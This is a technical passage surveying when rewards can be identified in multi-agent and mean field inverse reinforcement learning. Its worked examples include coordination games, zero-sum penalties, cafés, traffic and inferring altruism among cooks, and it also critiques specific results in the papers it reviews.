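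In the final version, Freihaut and Ramponi compare rewards learned from noisy and exact equilibria of a simple coordination game, over 10,000 runs. The rewards learned from noisy play created no new equilibria in which no player randomises, and they correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those learned from exact play. This is encouraging, but the result depends on which feasible reward the algorithm picks. The misleading rewards can still be in the feasible set, as the example with equal temperatures shows.

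### Does noise make the equilibrium unique?

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also claims that noise gives every game a single equilibrium. This is true of zero-sum games, and of other games if there is enough noise, but not of games in general.

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Let β be the inverse of the temperature. If each plays left with probability p, left is worth p and right is worth 1 − p, so in equilibrium

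p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

One solution is always p = ½. Near that point, a small increase in p raises the right-hand side by β/2 times as much. If β is at most 2, the right-hand side stays closer to ½ than p does, so there is no other solution. If β exceeds 2, there are two more. At β = 3, for example, the players can match mostly on left (p ≈ 0.93), match mostly on right (p ≈ 0.07) or choose at random (p = ½).

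*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) works out how the number of noisy equilibria depends on temperature in all population games with two strategies. The prisoner's dilemma and games where people prefer to act differently from each other have one at every temperature. Coordination games have one above a critical temperature and three below it. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) finds a similar critical temperature for two players whose temperatures can differ. In the stag hunt above, the extra equilibria appear when both players' temperature falls below about 0.28.

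Noise in players' choices can add equilibria. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) studies players who learn by trial and error and choose noisily. In some games with only one Nash equilibrium, the learning process has several resting points, and the extra ones don't correspond to any Nash equilibrium. Anyone who relies on a unique equilibrium therefore has to check uniqueness for each game. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) derives conditions that guarantee a unique equilibrium.

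The equations for inferring a reward hold in each equilibrium separately, so they remain valid when there are several. At β = 3, players who match mostly on left reveal that a match is worth 1. But if an observer pools groups in different equilibria, half favouring left and half favouring right, the data show an even split, which is consistent with any reward for matching, including a negative one. Players who are in the random equilibrium also split evenly, so their behaviour can't show whether they want to match or to differ, however long anyone watches them.

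Knowing the exact reward for matching would also not be enough to predict which side a new group would favour.

### Rewards that separate

Inference is easier if a player's reward is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other player's:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b)

In a one-shot game of this kind, the other player's action changes the reward for each of a player's own actions by the same amount. Player 1's choices therefore reveal the differences in R_A, whatever player 2 does, but contain no information about R_B.

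In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers as before, for example, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 4. At a temperature of 1, each player cooperates 27 per cent of the time, which reveals the loss of 1. The other player's gain of 4 doesn't affect anyone's choice, so the players would behave the same way if cooperation did nothing for the other player, or even harmed them. Their behaviour therefore can't show whether they face a social dilemma.

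In a zero-sum game, player 2's reward is −R_A − R_B, so player 2's choices reveal the differences in R_B that player 1's choices could not. Together, the two players' behaviour identifies the whole reward up to a constant. In a game with several states, each choice also affects future rewards, and the shaping problem can return.

The final version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper adds a condition for separable rewards that needn't be zero-sum. Under it, observing player 1 in two environments, against opponents who behave differently, can identify both R_A and R_B if a certain matrix has rank one less than its number of columns. The appendix gives this intended figure, while the main text gives a rank about twice as large, which is more than the number of columns. No game can meet even the corrected condition.

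To see why, suppose the opponents have two actions. In each state, adjust player 1's reward for facing each action so that its average rises by c₁ against the first opponent and c₂ against the second. This requires solving two equations with two unknowns, which is always possible if the opponents behave differently in that state. If they behave the same, there is even more freedom. Raising the average reward by the same amount in every state doesn't change player 1's behaviour, so the adjusted reward fits both environments. A third opponent could remove this particular ambiguity.

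### Competitive games

Two-player zero-sum games have a unique noisy equilibrium even when the rewards don't separate, and both players' choices are evidence about the same table of payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works out when this evidence is enough to determine the payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour gives m + n − 2 linear equations for mn payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, that is four equations for nine payoffs.

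If each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, the weights are identifiable exactly when the coefficient matrix of the equations has rank d. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

For example, suppose a footballer takes a penalty and the goalkeeper has to guess which way to dive. If both go left, the kicker loses θ₁ and the goalkeeper gains θ₁. If both go right, the amount is θ₂, and otherwise the payoff is 0. At a temperature of 1, suppose the kicker shoots left 36 per cent of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 52 per cent of the time. The two equations are

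0.52θ₁ − 0.48θ₂ = 0.57 (from the kicker)

0.36θ₁ − 0.64θ₂ = 0.09 (from the goalkeeper)

Solving them with unrounded figures gives θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1. The kicker mostly avoids the side where a save reduces the kicker's reward more.

If θ₁ and θ₂ were equal, both players would choose each side half the time. Both equations would then reduce to θ₁ = θ₂, so the rank would be one instead of two and the size of the payoffs would be undetermined. The rank condition therefore depends on how the players behave as well as on which features the observer chose, and someone designing a study can't be sure in advance that it will hold.

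### Scale and rationality

These calculations assume that the observer knows the players' temperature, which nobody does in practice. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that only the ratio of rewards to temperature affects behaviour, as in MF-AIRL. Careful players with little at stake therefore behave just like careless players with a lot at stake.

They fix the overall size of the reward weights by assumption, for example by requiring the squared weights to add up to one. The weights and the temperature are then jointly identifiable if the rank condition holds and the players don't all choose uniformly at random. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows.

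The assumed size is a convention, and an incorrect value has limited effects. Virk and colleagues tried sizes from a tenth to ten times the true size in a game with 20 actions per player. The estimated temperature was off by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features remained accurate. These estimates are enough to predict behaviour if people stay as noisy as they were in the data.

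Equilibrium behaviour isn't enough to compare the scale of people's rewards when their choices may differ in how noisy they are. If one driver avoids a jammed road more consistently than another, the first may mind delays more or may just pay closer attention. The societal reward adds up rewards across the population, so when agents have different reward functions, an error in the scale of one agent's reward gives that agent too much or too little weight.

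The observer also needs to know the players' temperatures to identify the noisy stag hunt from their different behaviour. If the temperatures are unknown, the game in which stag is always best fits the same data exactly, with a temperature of 1.47 for player 1 and 0.84 for player 2.

### Changing the rival's incentives

In games that aren't zero-sum, the observer needs another source of information about how one player's reward depends on another's actions. Economists who study competition between firms often use an exclusion restriction, which means they look for something that changes one firm's reward but doesn't directly affect its rival's.

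Suppose two cafés decide each week whether to open on Sunday. The first gets 0 if it stays closed, c if it opens alone and c − d if both open. Its temperature is 1, the rival opens on 20 per cent of Sundays, and the first café opens on 65 per cent. This implies

c − 0.2d = 0.6

The equation fits a café that loses customers to its rival (c = 1, d = 2), one that is unaffected by it (c = 0.6, d = 0) and one that benefits because two open cafés draw more people to the street (c = 0.4, d = −1). The café's behaviour so far therefore can't show whether its relationship with the rival is competitive or cooperative.

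Now the rival's supplier drops its surcharge for Sunday deliveries. The rival starts opening on 70 per cent of Sundays, and the first café cuts back to 40 per cent. This gives a second equation, c − 0.7d = −0.4. Solving the two equations gives c = 1 and d = 2, so the cafés are competitors.

The surcharge works because it changes how often the rival opens without changing what the first café earns in any given situation. If the same supplier served both cafés, the first café's costs would have changed too, and the calculation would mix the two effects. The economist usually can't tell from the cafés' choices alone whether the restriction holds, and so has to argue for it from knowledge of the industry. If the rival has k actions rather than two, the observer needs to see k different mixes of them, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

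Freihaut and Ramponi similarly point out that a new opponent changes a player's environment, and may be easier to arrange than new physical conditions. Their theorem gives the same rank condition as in the one-agent case, but it assumes that the player's average reward is the same against both opponents. That assumption is natural if opponents affect only which state comes next, but a change in the average can itself be informative, as with the cafés. Watching the same player in several groups can provide similar variation.

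If today's choice affects tomorrow's options, exclusion restrictions don't remove the ambiguity from shaping. Economists commonly deal with it by fixing the discount factor and setting the reward for one action, such as staying closed, to zero in every state. For a single agent, the formula at the start of this section then becomes

0 = α log π(closed | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, closed) v(s′)

Each state gives one equation and one unknown, v(s), and because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. However, staying closed may not be worth the same in every state. A café with staff on contract loses more by closing than one without. The learned reward would shift that loss onto other actions and states, and could then give wrong predictions if the transitions changed.

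### How many observations it takes

So far, the observer has known everyone's policy exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of observations needed when both the policies and the transitions have to be estimated. For two noisy players, ignoring logarithmic factors, their method needs at most on the order of

γ² R²ₘₐₓ |S| |A| |B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

samples. Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions, Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, ε is the tolerated gain from deviating, and Δ is the probability of the rarest action. The observer must also be able to sample the outcome of any joint action in any state, which is realistic for a simulator but seldom for a street.

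The bound grows steeply as Δ shrinks. If the rarest action has a probability of 1 per cent instead of 10, the bound is 10,000 times larger. Rational players seldom take bad actions, so the observer learns little about those actions. A small temperature therefore makes Δ smaller, although the paper says it helps to keep Δ large. Very noisy players also make the reward hard to learn, because small errors in estimating their policy turn into large errors in the reward.

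With more players, the product |A||B| becomes the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with 5 actions each have 390,625 times as many joint actions as two such players. The product comes from an upper bound for one method that samples every joint action equally often, so it doesn't prove that every method needs this much data. But if a reward can depend on the others' actions in any way, it has a separate value for each joint action, and no method can learn all these values without either observing every joint action or assuming some structure.

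More data also can't shrink the feasible reward set itself. With unlimited samples the observer would know the set exactly, but the stag hunt and the free-riding game could both still be in it.

Mean field games avoid the exponential growth, but the observer must then learn how the reward changes with the mean field μ. This is difficult if the recordings show only one mean field flow.

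## What does watching one population leave undetermined?

Suppose an observer records the two-road game every morning for a year, and 60 per cent of drivers always take the first road. The first road must then give a reward of −0.6, the same as the second. The recordings contain no evidence about what reward it would give if 30 or 90 per cent of drivers took it. In earlier sections, the learner found the right reward, −x, only because it already knew that the reward had the form −θx.

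Without that knowledge, very different rewards fit the same year of traffic:

| Reward on the first road | What drivers want | Share on the first road if the second road's reward falls to −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −x | An empty road | 0.8 |
| −0.6 | Nothing to do with other drivers | 1 |
| x − 1.2 | Company | 0, 0.4 or 1 |

Drivers with the reward −x compete for road space, while drivers with the reward x − 1.2 want to coordinate. Under x − 1.2, the 60 per cent split is fragile, because a few extra drivers on the first road would make it more attractive and draw in the rest. This reward satisfies the equilibrium conditions, but an observer who saw the split survive small disturbances could rule it out.

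The same gap exists in every mean field game. Let δ(s, a, μ) be any function that equals zero at every mean field in the demonstrated flow. Adding δ to the reward doesn't change what an agent in the demonstrated crowd receives, whatever it does, so its best responses stay the same. Noisy choices don't resolve the ambiguity, since noisy agents also respond only to the crowd they face. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from shaping.

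Longer games help a little, because the mean field changes from step to step. But a game with 10 states and 50 steps shows the reward at most at 50 points in a nine-dimensional space of possible populations. A neural network will output a reward for every other point, but those values depend on the network's design and training, not on evidence.

### Concave utilities

One class of mean field games puts some limits on how the reward can depend on the crowd. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that an agent spends in state s taking action a. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), which is linear in d. Concave-utility reinforcement learning maximises F(d), where F can be any concave function. This covers agents who explore, avoid risk or stay close to a habit. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse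 Game Theory*, build on an earlier proof that each such problem is equivalent to a mean field game with the individual reward

r(s, a, d) = ∂F/∂d(s, a)

Here d describes the crowd's actions as well as its states. The beach game fits this pattern. Its F is the average of −|a − stall| over the crowd plus the entropy of the crowd's positions, and the derivative of F is the beach reward minus a constant.

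As in MFIRL, a reward is feasible if no agent could gain by deviating while the crowd keeps to its observed distribution dᴱ. This condition involves the reward only at dᴱ, so the reward's values at all other distributions are unconstrained. As Çelikok and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many distributions even when states and actions are finite, so the reward can't be stored in a table and the learner has to choose a class of functions. If the feasibility condition is convex in the parameters of that class and the rewards are smooth, an existing algorithm gets within ε of a feasible reward in O(1/ε²) steps, though that reward may not be the true one.

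Their feasible set contains every function of s, a and d that meets the condition, including some that are not the gradient of any concave F. Requiring the reward to be the gradient of a concave F would shrink the set. With two options, concavity means that an option can't become relatively more attractive as more people choose it. On the two roads, this rules out x − 1.2 but keeps both −x and −0.6. A learner who assumes a concave utility therefore excludes the possibility that people prefer company before looking at any data.

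Çelikok and colleagues illustrate the class with a ship's captain who prefers port A but sails to port B, because the way to A passes through dangerous waters and the captain expects to make mistakes. Ordinary IRL wrongly excludes the captain's true reward, because sailing to A would be optimal under it. A model that includes a penalty for departing from a low-effort routine can allow for that reward. But the behaviour reflects only the combined effect of the captain's preferences and the penalty, so an observer who doesn't know the routine and the size of the penalty can't rule out that the captain simply prefers B.

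### Harm that falls on everyone equally

Recordings of more populations could in principle fill in the missing values of r(s, a, μ), except for any added term h(μ) that depends only on the population. A single agent is too small to change μ, so h(μ) adds the same amount to its total reward under every policy and cancels when policies are compared. The rewards r and r + h(μ) therefore have the same Nash equilibria for every starting population and transition function.

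The average-quality term in INVEST, the test game in which firms pay to improve their products, is of this kind. With its weight written as c, the reward is

r = 0.3s/10 − c⟨μ⟩ − 0.2a

where s is the firm's quality, ⟨μ⟩ is the average quality of all firms, and a is 1 if the firm invests. The appendix by Chen and colleagues sets c at 0.2 and starts the firms evenly spread over qualities 0 to 9. A firm that doesn't invest keeps its current quality.

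No number of equilibrium demonstrations can reveal c, because it plays no part in a selfish firm's decisions. But it does affect the average reward at each step, which is

(0.03 − c)⟨μ⟩ − 0.2 × (share of firms investing)

With c = 0.2, investment hurts the industry through both the fee and the higher average quality, so the social optimum is for nobody to invest. Average quality then stays at 4.5, and the average reward at each step is 0.135 − 0.9 = −0.765. Over 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about −30.2.

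The same formulas give the return when firms invest selfishly. The figures below use the transition function from Chen and colleagues' test with changed dynamics, where firms improve faster while average quality is below 5 instead of below 4.

| Total return per firm (calculated) | c = 0 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever invests | 5 | −30 |
| Firms invest selfishly | 9 | −55 |

The selfish firms make exactly the same choices in both columns. Their investment benefits the industry if c is below about 0.025 and harms it otherwise. A regulator deciding whether to tax or subsidise investment therefore needs to know c, even though it isn't needed to forecast what selfish firms will do.

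These calculations also cast doubt on the return of −35.051 that Chen and colleagues report for the true social optimum in the changed-dynamics test. Under the printed formula, firms could do better by doing nothing, since the new threshold affects only firms that invest. The figure doesn't match the selfish equilibrium either. The experiment may have used a different reward from the printed one, or the search for the optimum may have stopped at a worse policy. MFIRL's low policy deviation in this test is also hard to explain, because that score compares social optima, which depend on c.

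### Observing payoffs

An observer who could see the firms' profits could tell a return of 9 from one of −55. In *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, Liu, Mou and Zhang (2022) study what an observer can learn from payoff data in continuous-time games. For each starting population, their observer knows the total cost an agent can expect from each starting position. They prove that the observer can then recover either the running cost, which agents incur throughout the game, or the terminal cost, which they incur at the end, if the other is known. If the running cost doesn't change over time, the observer can recover both.

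The theorems require strong conditions. An agent's cost must depend analytically on the density of agents at its own position, meaning that a power series describes the dependence. INVEST uses average quality, which is not a local density, so the theorems don't cover it. The proofs also use starting populations of less than full size.

A further condition is that the cost is zero wherever the density is zero, and Liu and colleagues show that uniqueness can fail without it. For example, adding a fixed amount to everyone's cost in the first half of the game and subtracting it in the second half would leave every total unchanged. The condition also excludes preferences for certain places, such as wanting to be near the ice cream stall on the beach even when nobody else is there.

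*Reconstructing a state-independent cost function in a mean-field game model* (2024) works with full-size populations but assumes that the cost depends on density and not on position. It leaves open the case where the cost, like the beach reward, is the sum of an unknown preference for places and an unknown response to crowding. A book on such problems by Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025) describes the field as still in its infancy.

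All these results assume one shared reward function. In *Unique determination of cost functions in a multipopulation mean field game model*, Ren, Soedjak and Wang (2023) allow several interacting populations with different costs. They show that data on just one population can sometimes determine the costs, if the costs have a simplified form and the interaction between the populations meets mild extra conditions.

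### Different starting populations

Payoffs are often private, while the movements of a crowd are easier to record. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, ask how much an observer can learn from several crowds that play the same game from different starting points. In their games, an agent has a state X with n dimensions and chooses an action α. Its state changes by

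dX = (AX + Bα) dt + σ dW

where dW is random noise. At each moment the agent pays

XᵀQX + αᵀRα + XᵀQ̄x̄

where x̄ is the average state of the population, and it pays a similar cost at the end. The observer knows A, B and σ, and sees the population's mean and covariance at every moment, but no individual agents. B must be invertible, so agents can steer in every direction.

The best action has the form α = −(KₜX + kₜ). The matrix Kₜ is the same for every starting population, while kₜ depends on the path of the mean. The observer can find them in two steps:

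1. **Find Kₜ from the covariance.** A covariance matrix is symmetric, so one crowd gives n(n + 1)/2 equations for the n² entries of Kₜ. With two dimensions, that is three equations for four unknowns. A second crowd with a sufficiently different spread supplies what is missing. With one dimension, a single crowd is enough.
2. **Find kₜ from the mean.** Once Kₜ is known, the movement of the mean determines kₜ for each crowd in the data.

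Predicting how a new crowd would behave takes more data. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that n starting populations with linearly independent means are enough, as long as step 1 succeeds and Kₜ varies enough over time. Even then, the costs are not uniquely determined. Doubling all of them leaves every path the same, as do some less obvious changes, so the method returns only one of the sets of costs that fit.

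In tests on 100 random two-dimensional games, with two starting populations in each, the median relative error in the reconstructed paths was typically below 1 per cent, but the error in R, the cost of acting, stayed large. The simulated paths contained no measurement error. Since the method relies on rates of change, which are hard to estimate from noisy data, it might do much worse on real crowds.

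A few crowds are enough because the reward's form is known. The interaction term is proportional to the mean, just as −θx is proportional to traffic, so a few observations determine it everywhere, which they could not do if it were an arbitrary curve. The theory also requires Q̄ to be positive semidefinite, which means agents never gain from being on the same side as the crowd. Agents who like to follow the crowd are outside the model, so this method could not discover them.

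The cost contains no term in x̄ alone. Adding x̄² to every agent's cost would leave all the paths the same, so the observer would not detect the added term.

### Shocks that hit everyone

Common noise, such as a storm or a jump in electricity demand that affects the whole population at once, can give an observer the variety they need by pushing the same population through many different flows. Agents then need policies that respond to the crowd, and their responses contain information about how the reward depends on the crowd.

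Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, use this to estimate unknown parameters θ of a game whose form is otherwise known. To avoid solving a new game for each candidate θ, they solve one larger game in which θ is drawn at random at the start and every agent sees it. The solution is a policy that takes θ as an input. They simulate the policy for many values of θ, train a neural network to estimate how likely any observation is under each value, and use Bayes' rule to find the most probable θ for the real data.

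They call two values of θ consistent if both give the observations the same probability distribution. A consistent value leads to a policy that is also an equilibrium of the true game, under these conditions:

- The equilibrium gives a unique distribution of states and actions.
- The transition function does not depend on θ.
- The observer sees the population's states and actions at every step.
- The observer can work out the shocks from these data, as when everyone can see whether a bar is open.

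Watching one population recovers the equilibrium policy but not necessarily θ. A game family is identifiable if no two different values of θ are consistent with the same observed behavior. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that a family is identifiable if, however the population behaves, any two different values of θ lead to best responses with no outcome in common.

That condition is stricter than it needs to be. On the two roads, θ = 1 and θ = 1.1 lead to equilibria with 60 and 55 per cent of drivers on the first road, so an observer can tell them apart. But the condition fails, because if everyone were on the first road, the best response under either value would be to take the second. The paper also gives a simpler condition, which requires the two values to produce flows that don't overlap. It can never separate two rewards, because a reward doesn't affect which flows are possible. The paper's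 worked example separates two transition functions. No shock could reveal c in INVEST.

The evidence that common noise helps identify rewards therefore comes mostly from simulations. In a version of the beach game with a bar, the reward had one unknown parameter between 0 and 2.5. With 100 recorded runs, the method estimated it accurately using the crowd's positions at only 5 of the 20 time steps. In a harder test, people moved around a district of nine squares, and the unknowns were the attraction of each square and the strength of a congestion penalty. For each of three layouts, a single run was enough to recover the pattern of attractions.

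In both tests, the method outperformed an adapted version of MFIRL, even though MFIRL also had access to the population's actions. But MFIRL was not designed for common noise, so this comparison isn't a strong test of learning individual rewards in general.

In the district test, the main version of the method assumed that the nine attractions add up to one, which fixes their overall level because behaviour can't reveal it. The method also assumed a congestion penalty between 0 and 5, so it could measure how much people dislike a crowd but could not detect that they enjoy one. A fourth experiment used public data from the French electricity market, but Lambrecht and Laurière describe that model as deliberately stylised and don't claim that it predicts well.

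### When the form is known

If the form of the game is known in enough detail, behaviour can determine some costs exactly. In the game studied by Cao and colleagues, agents use a shared resource, and each agent's cost has terms for its own labour, its own state X and the population's average state, weighted by c_α, cₓ and c_μ respectively. A regulator sets cₓ and c_μ, and wants to learn c_α from the agents' actions, which have the form k(t)X + b(t).

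The slope k(t) measures how strongly agents react to their own state, so it determines c_α relative to cₓ when the dynamics are known. In a simulation with 100 agents, the estimate was off by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the simulated agents followed the linear rule exactly, so the simulation didn't test how the method handles deviations from the rule, which real people's behavior would contain.

The weight c_μ affects behaviour only through b(t), where it is multiplied by the agents' altruism level. If agents are selfish, the product is zero and c_μ cannot be inferred from behaviour, just as c cannot be in INVEST. If they are partly altruistic, they react to the harm they cause, but weak concern about a large harm produces the same behaviour as strong concern about a small one.

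## Can self-interest be told apart from concern for others?

Suppose Ana shares a flat with Ben and washes up on 73 per cent of evenings. At a temperature of 1, this means washing up is worth one unit more to her than leaving the dishes. She may like a clean kitchen enough to make the effort worthwhile. Or she may gain nothing herself and do it for Ben, who values a clean kitchen at 2. Or she may resent Ben but want a clean kitchen so badly that she washes up anyway.

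Now suppose Ana moves in with Cem, who doesn't care about the kitchen. Let λ be her altruism level, the weight she puts on her flatmate's reward relative to her own. The three explanations then predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | Ana's own gain from washing up | λ | Washes up with Ben | Washes up with Cem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a clean kitchen | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Cares about Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
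| Resents Ben | 2 | −0.5 | 73% | 88% |

The comparison distinguishes the three explanations because Ben and Cem want different things. If Cem also valued a clean kitchen at 2, Ana would wash up on 73 per cent of evenings under all three.

The observer in this example already knows what Ben and Cem want. Usually, the observer would also have to learn this from their behaviour, which may depend on how much they care about Ana.

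### Own reward plus a share of everyone else's

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this harder problem. They give each agent i a separate reward function rᵢ and a separate altruism level λᵢ, so agents can want different things and also differ in how much they care about each other. In a group of n agents, agent i maximises the effective reward

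Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ(s, aₖ)

The second term is λᵢ times the average reward of the other agents. A selfish agent has λᵢ = 0, and an agent with a negative λᵢ gains when others lose.

This formula covers both pure competition and pure cooperation. If every agent has λ = −1, each one's effective reward is its own reward minus the average of the others' rewards. These effective rewards sum to zero, so the game is purely competitive. If every agent has λ = n − 1, each gives everyone's reward the same weight as its own, so they all maximise the same total. With three agents, this requires λ = 2, because at λ = 1 an agent gives each of the other two agents' rewards only half the weight of its own.

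An agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action. Ana can therefore raise Ben's reward only by changing the state, as she does when she cleans a dirty kitchen. In a game with a single move, altruism would not affect anyone's choice.

### Why one group leaves the answer open

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume in their theory that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, with a temperature α that is the same for everyone and known to the observer. Agent i's policy then satisfies

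α log πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σₖ≠ᵢ r̄ₖ(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

Here r̄ₖ(s) is partner k's average reward in state s under k's policy, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when agent i takes action a and the partners follow their policies.

The partners' rewards enter the equation only as an amount that depends on the state. If agent i valued the same states equally out of self-interest, it would behave the same way. An observer can therefore lower the altruism level λᵢ and add the missing amount to agent i's own reward rᵢ without changing its predicted behaviour. Even if the observer knows every altruism level, the usual ambiguity from potential-based shaping remains.

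Observing agent i in a second group helps separate self-interest from concern for others in two ways. New partners behave differently, so agent i's actions lead to different states, much as they would in a second environment. New partners can also have different reward functions, which changes the effective reward of an agent who cares about them.

The theorem requires each agent to appear in two groups that lead to different enough transitions for that agent to meet the rank condition of 2|S| − 1, which Rolland and colleagues found for one agent in two environments. The behaviour of n + 1 agents then determines every altruism level exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough for each agent to appear twice, as with the three possible pairs of Ana, Ben and Cem.

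### How the proof works

The proof supposes that an observer's estimate of λᵢ is wrong by some amount δ, and asks what else could change to leave all the behaviour the same. It rules out three possibilities:

- **The agent's expected future reward, V.** The rank condition allows V to change only by a constant, but an error in λᵢ has different effects in different states.
- **The agent's own reward.** It could absorb the error in one group, but the other group has different partners and would need a different adjustment. The agent has the same rᵢ in both.
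- **The partners' rewards.** Multiplying them all by λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ) would cancel the error. But the partners' rewards would then no longer explain the partners' own behaviour.

The argument assumes that the partners' average rewards vary between states and between groups, which the rank condition doesn't guarantee. Suppose Ben and Cem want nothing for themselves but care about Ana to different degrees. They behave differently, so the rank condition can hold. But Ana's altruism multiplies rewards of zero, so her behavior can't reveal it. The theorem therefore also needs partners' wishes to differ enough to reveal altruism. Although partners who want nothing are rare, those with similar tastes are common and provide little evidence about altruism.

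The estimate of λ also depends on the assumption that everyone has the same temperature. If they do, an error in that temperature rescales all the rewards together and leaves λ unchanged. But if Ben is selfish and his temperature is twice what the observer believes, his rewards look half as large as they are, so Ana's concern for him looks twice as strong as it is.

### Two methods of estimation

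Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods that return a range of plausible answers instead of a single one. The Direct Reward Posterior (DRP) takes candidate rewards and altruism levels, computes the noisy equilibrium they imply for each group, and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be under that equilibrium. Computing the equilibria is slow, and the method assumes that each game has only one equilibrium, which isn't true in general.

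The Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior (PORP) avoids computing equilibria. For each group, it first samples policies that could plausibly have produced the recordings. It then weights each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels in proportion to exp(−c × gap). The gap measures how far the sampled policies are from an equilibrium under that candidate, and c sets how strongly the method penalises this distance.

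One version of the gap adapts the Nash imitation gap to noisy agents, and requires a best response for every agent. The policy stability gap is cheaper. It takes the sampled policies as given, calculates the value of each action, and uses the quantal response formula to find each agent's soft response σᵢ. The gap is

maxᵢ Σₛ D_KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ σᵢ(· | s))

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a candidate makes washing up worth one unit to Ana, her soft response is to wash up 73 per cent of the time, which matches her behaviour and gives a gap of zero. If a candidate makes it worth nothing, the soft response is 50 per cent and the gap is about 0.11.

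With the policy stability gap, PORP still partly relies on the assumption that agents play a quantal response equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it as free of that assumption. The gap is zero exactly when agents play such an equilibrium, so the method tolerates departures from equilibrium but favours rewards that make the behaviour look like one.

### Results in random games

The main test used random games with three players, 512 states and 5 actions. Four agents could form four groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split across the four. Villin and Dimitrakakis scaled the mean squared error so that random guessing would score 1.

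| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL and MA-AIRL, two existing methods for learning a separate reward for each agent, to include altruism, but did not extend either to several groups. The fair comparison for both is therefore PORP with one group (0.352), and much of PORP's remaining advantage comes from the extra groups.

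True altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. If random guessing means picking a number uniformly from this range, an error of 0.024 means estimates were off by about 0.6 on average, and an error of 0.352 means they were off by about 2.4. Answering zero every time would give an error of 0.5, which is lower than MAMQL's.

Surprisingly, DRP did almost as well with one group as with four. One possible reason is that the agents' own rewards were all 0 or 1 and the methods were given this range. If some actions in a state earn 0 and others earn 1, adding the same amount to all of them would push some rewards outside the range. This rules out many of the adjustments that could hide an error in λ. However, PORP was given the same range and still needed the extra groups.

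DRP did worse in games with four players, where its estimates got worse as the number of recordings grew. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets. In these games, one group gave very poor estimates of altruism and rewards, while five groups gave much better ones. For a fixed number of recordings, there was a trade-off between having more groups and having more recordings of each group. In the three-player games, DRP took about 100 minutes per run, compared with about six for PORP with the policy stability gap.

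In the preprint of the same paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) also varied the demonstrators' noise and found inference difficult when agents acted almost randomly or almost perfectly. It isn't clear which of these cases the main tests resembled. The formulas define β as the inverse temperature, so the value of 0.1 used in the random games would make the agents very noisy. But the paper says that a prior favouring small values of β favours confident behaviour, which would be true if β were the temperature itself.

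### Kind and unkind kitchen partners

The second test was a cooking game with three cooks, two of whom worked each shift. The first cook's own reward came from delivering soup, the second's from both cooking and delivering it, and the third's from cooking it. All three were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Cooks could help each other by passing ingredients or hinder each other by blocking the pot.

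Villin and Dimitrakakis learned the cooks' rewards from 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or split across the three possible pairs. They then replaced one cook with an AI partner that maximised

r̂ᵢ + λ_AI r̂ₖ

where r̂ᵢ is the learned reward of the cook it replaced and r̂ₖ is that of the remaining cook. They varied λ_AI from −8 to 8, far beyond anything in the recordings. The remaining cook pursued its own true reward selfishly. They compared each partner with one built from the true rewards, measuring the difference in policy and the difference in how well the remaining cook did.

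| Method | Error in cooks' own rewards | Error in partner's policy | Error in remaining cook's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded policy | none learned | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, PORP's partners closely matched those built from the true rewards across the whole range of λ_AI. Raising λ_AI under MAMQL's rewards did not help the remaining cook, and sometimes left the cook worse off. If the learned reward r̂ₖ is wrong, a partner that gives it a weight of 8 strongly pursues something the cook doesn't want.

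A close match in policy isn't enough, as the results for copying show. The copied policy was closer on average to the right one than MAMQL's was, but it gave the largest error in the cook's return because its level of kindness couldn't change.

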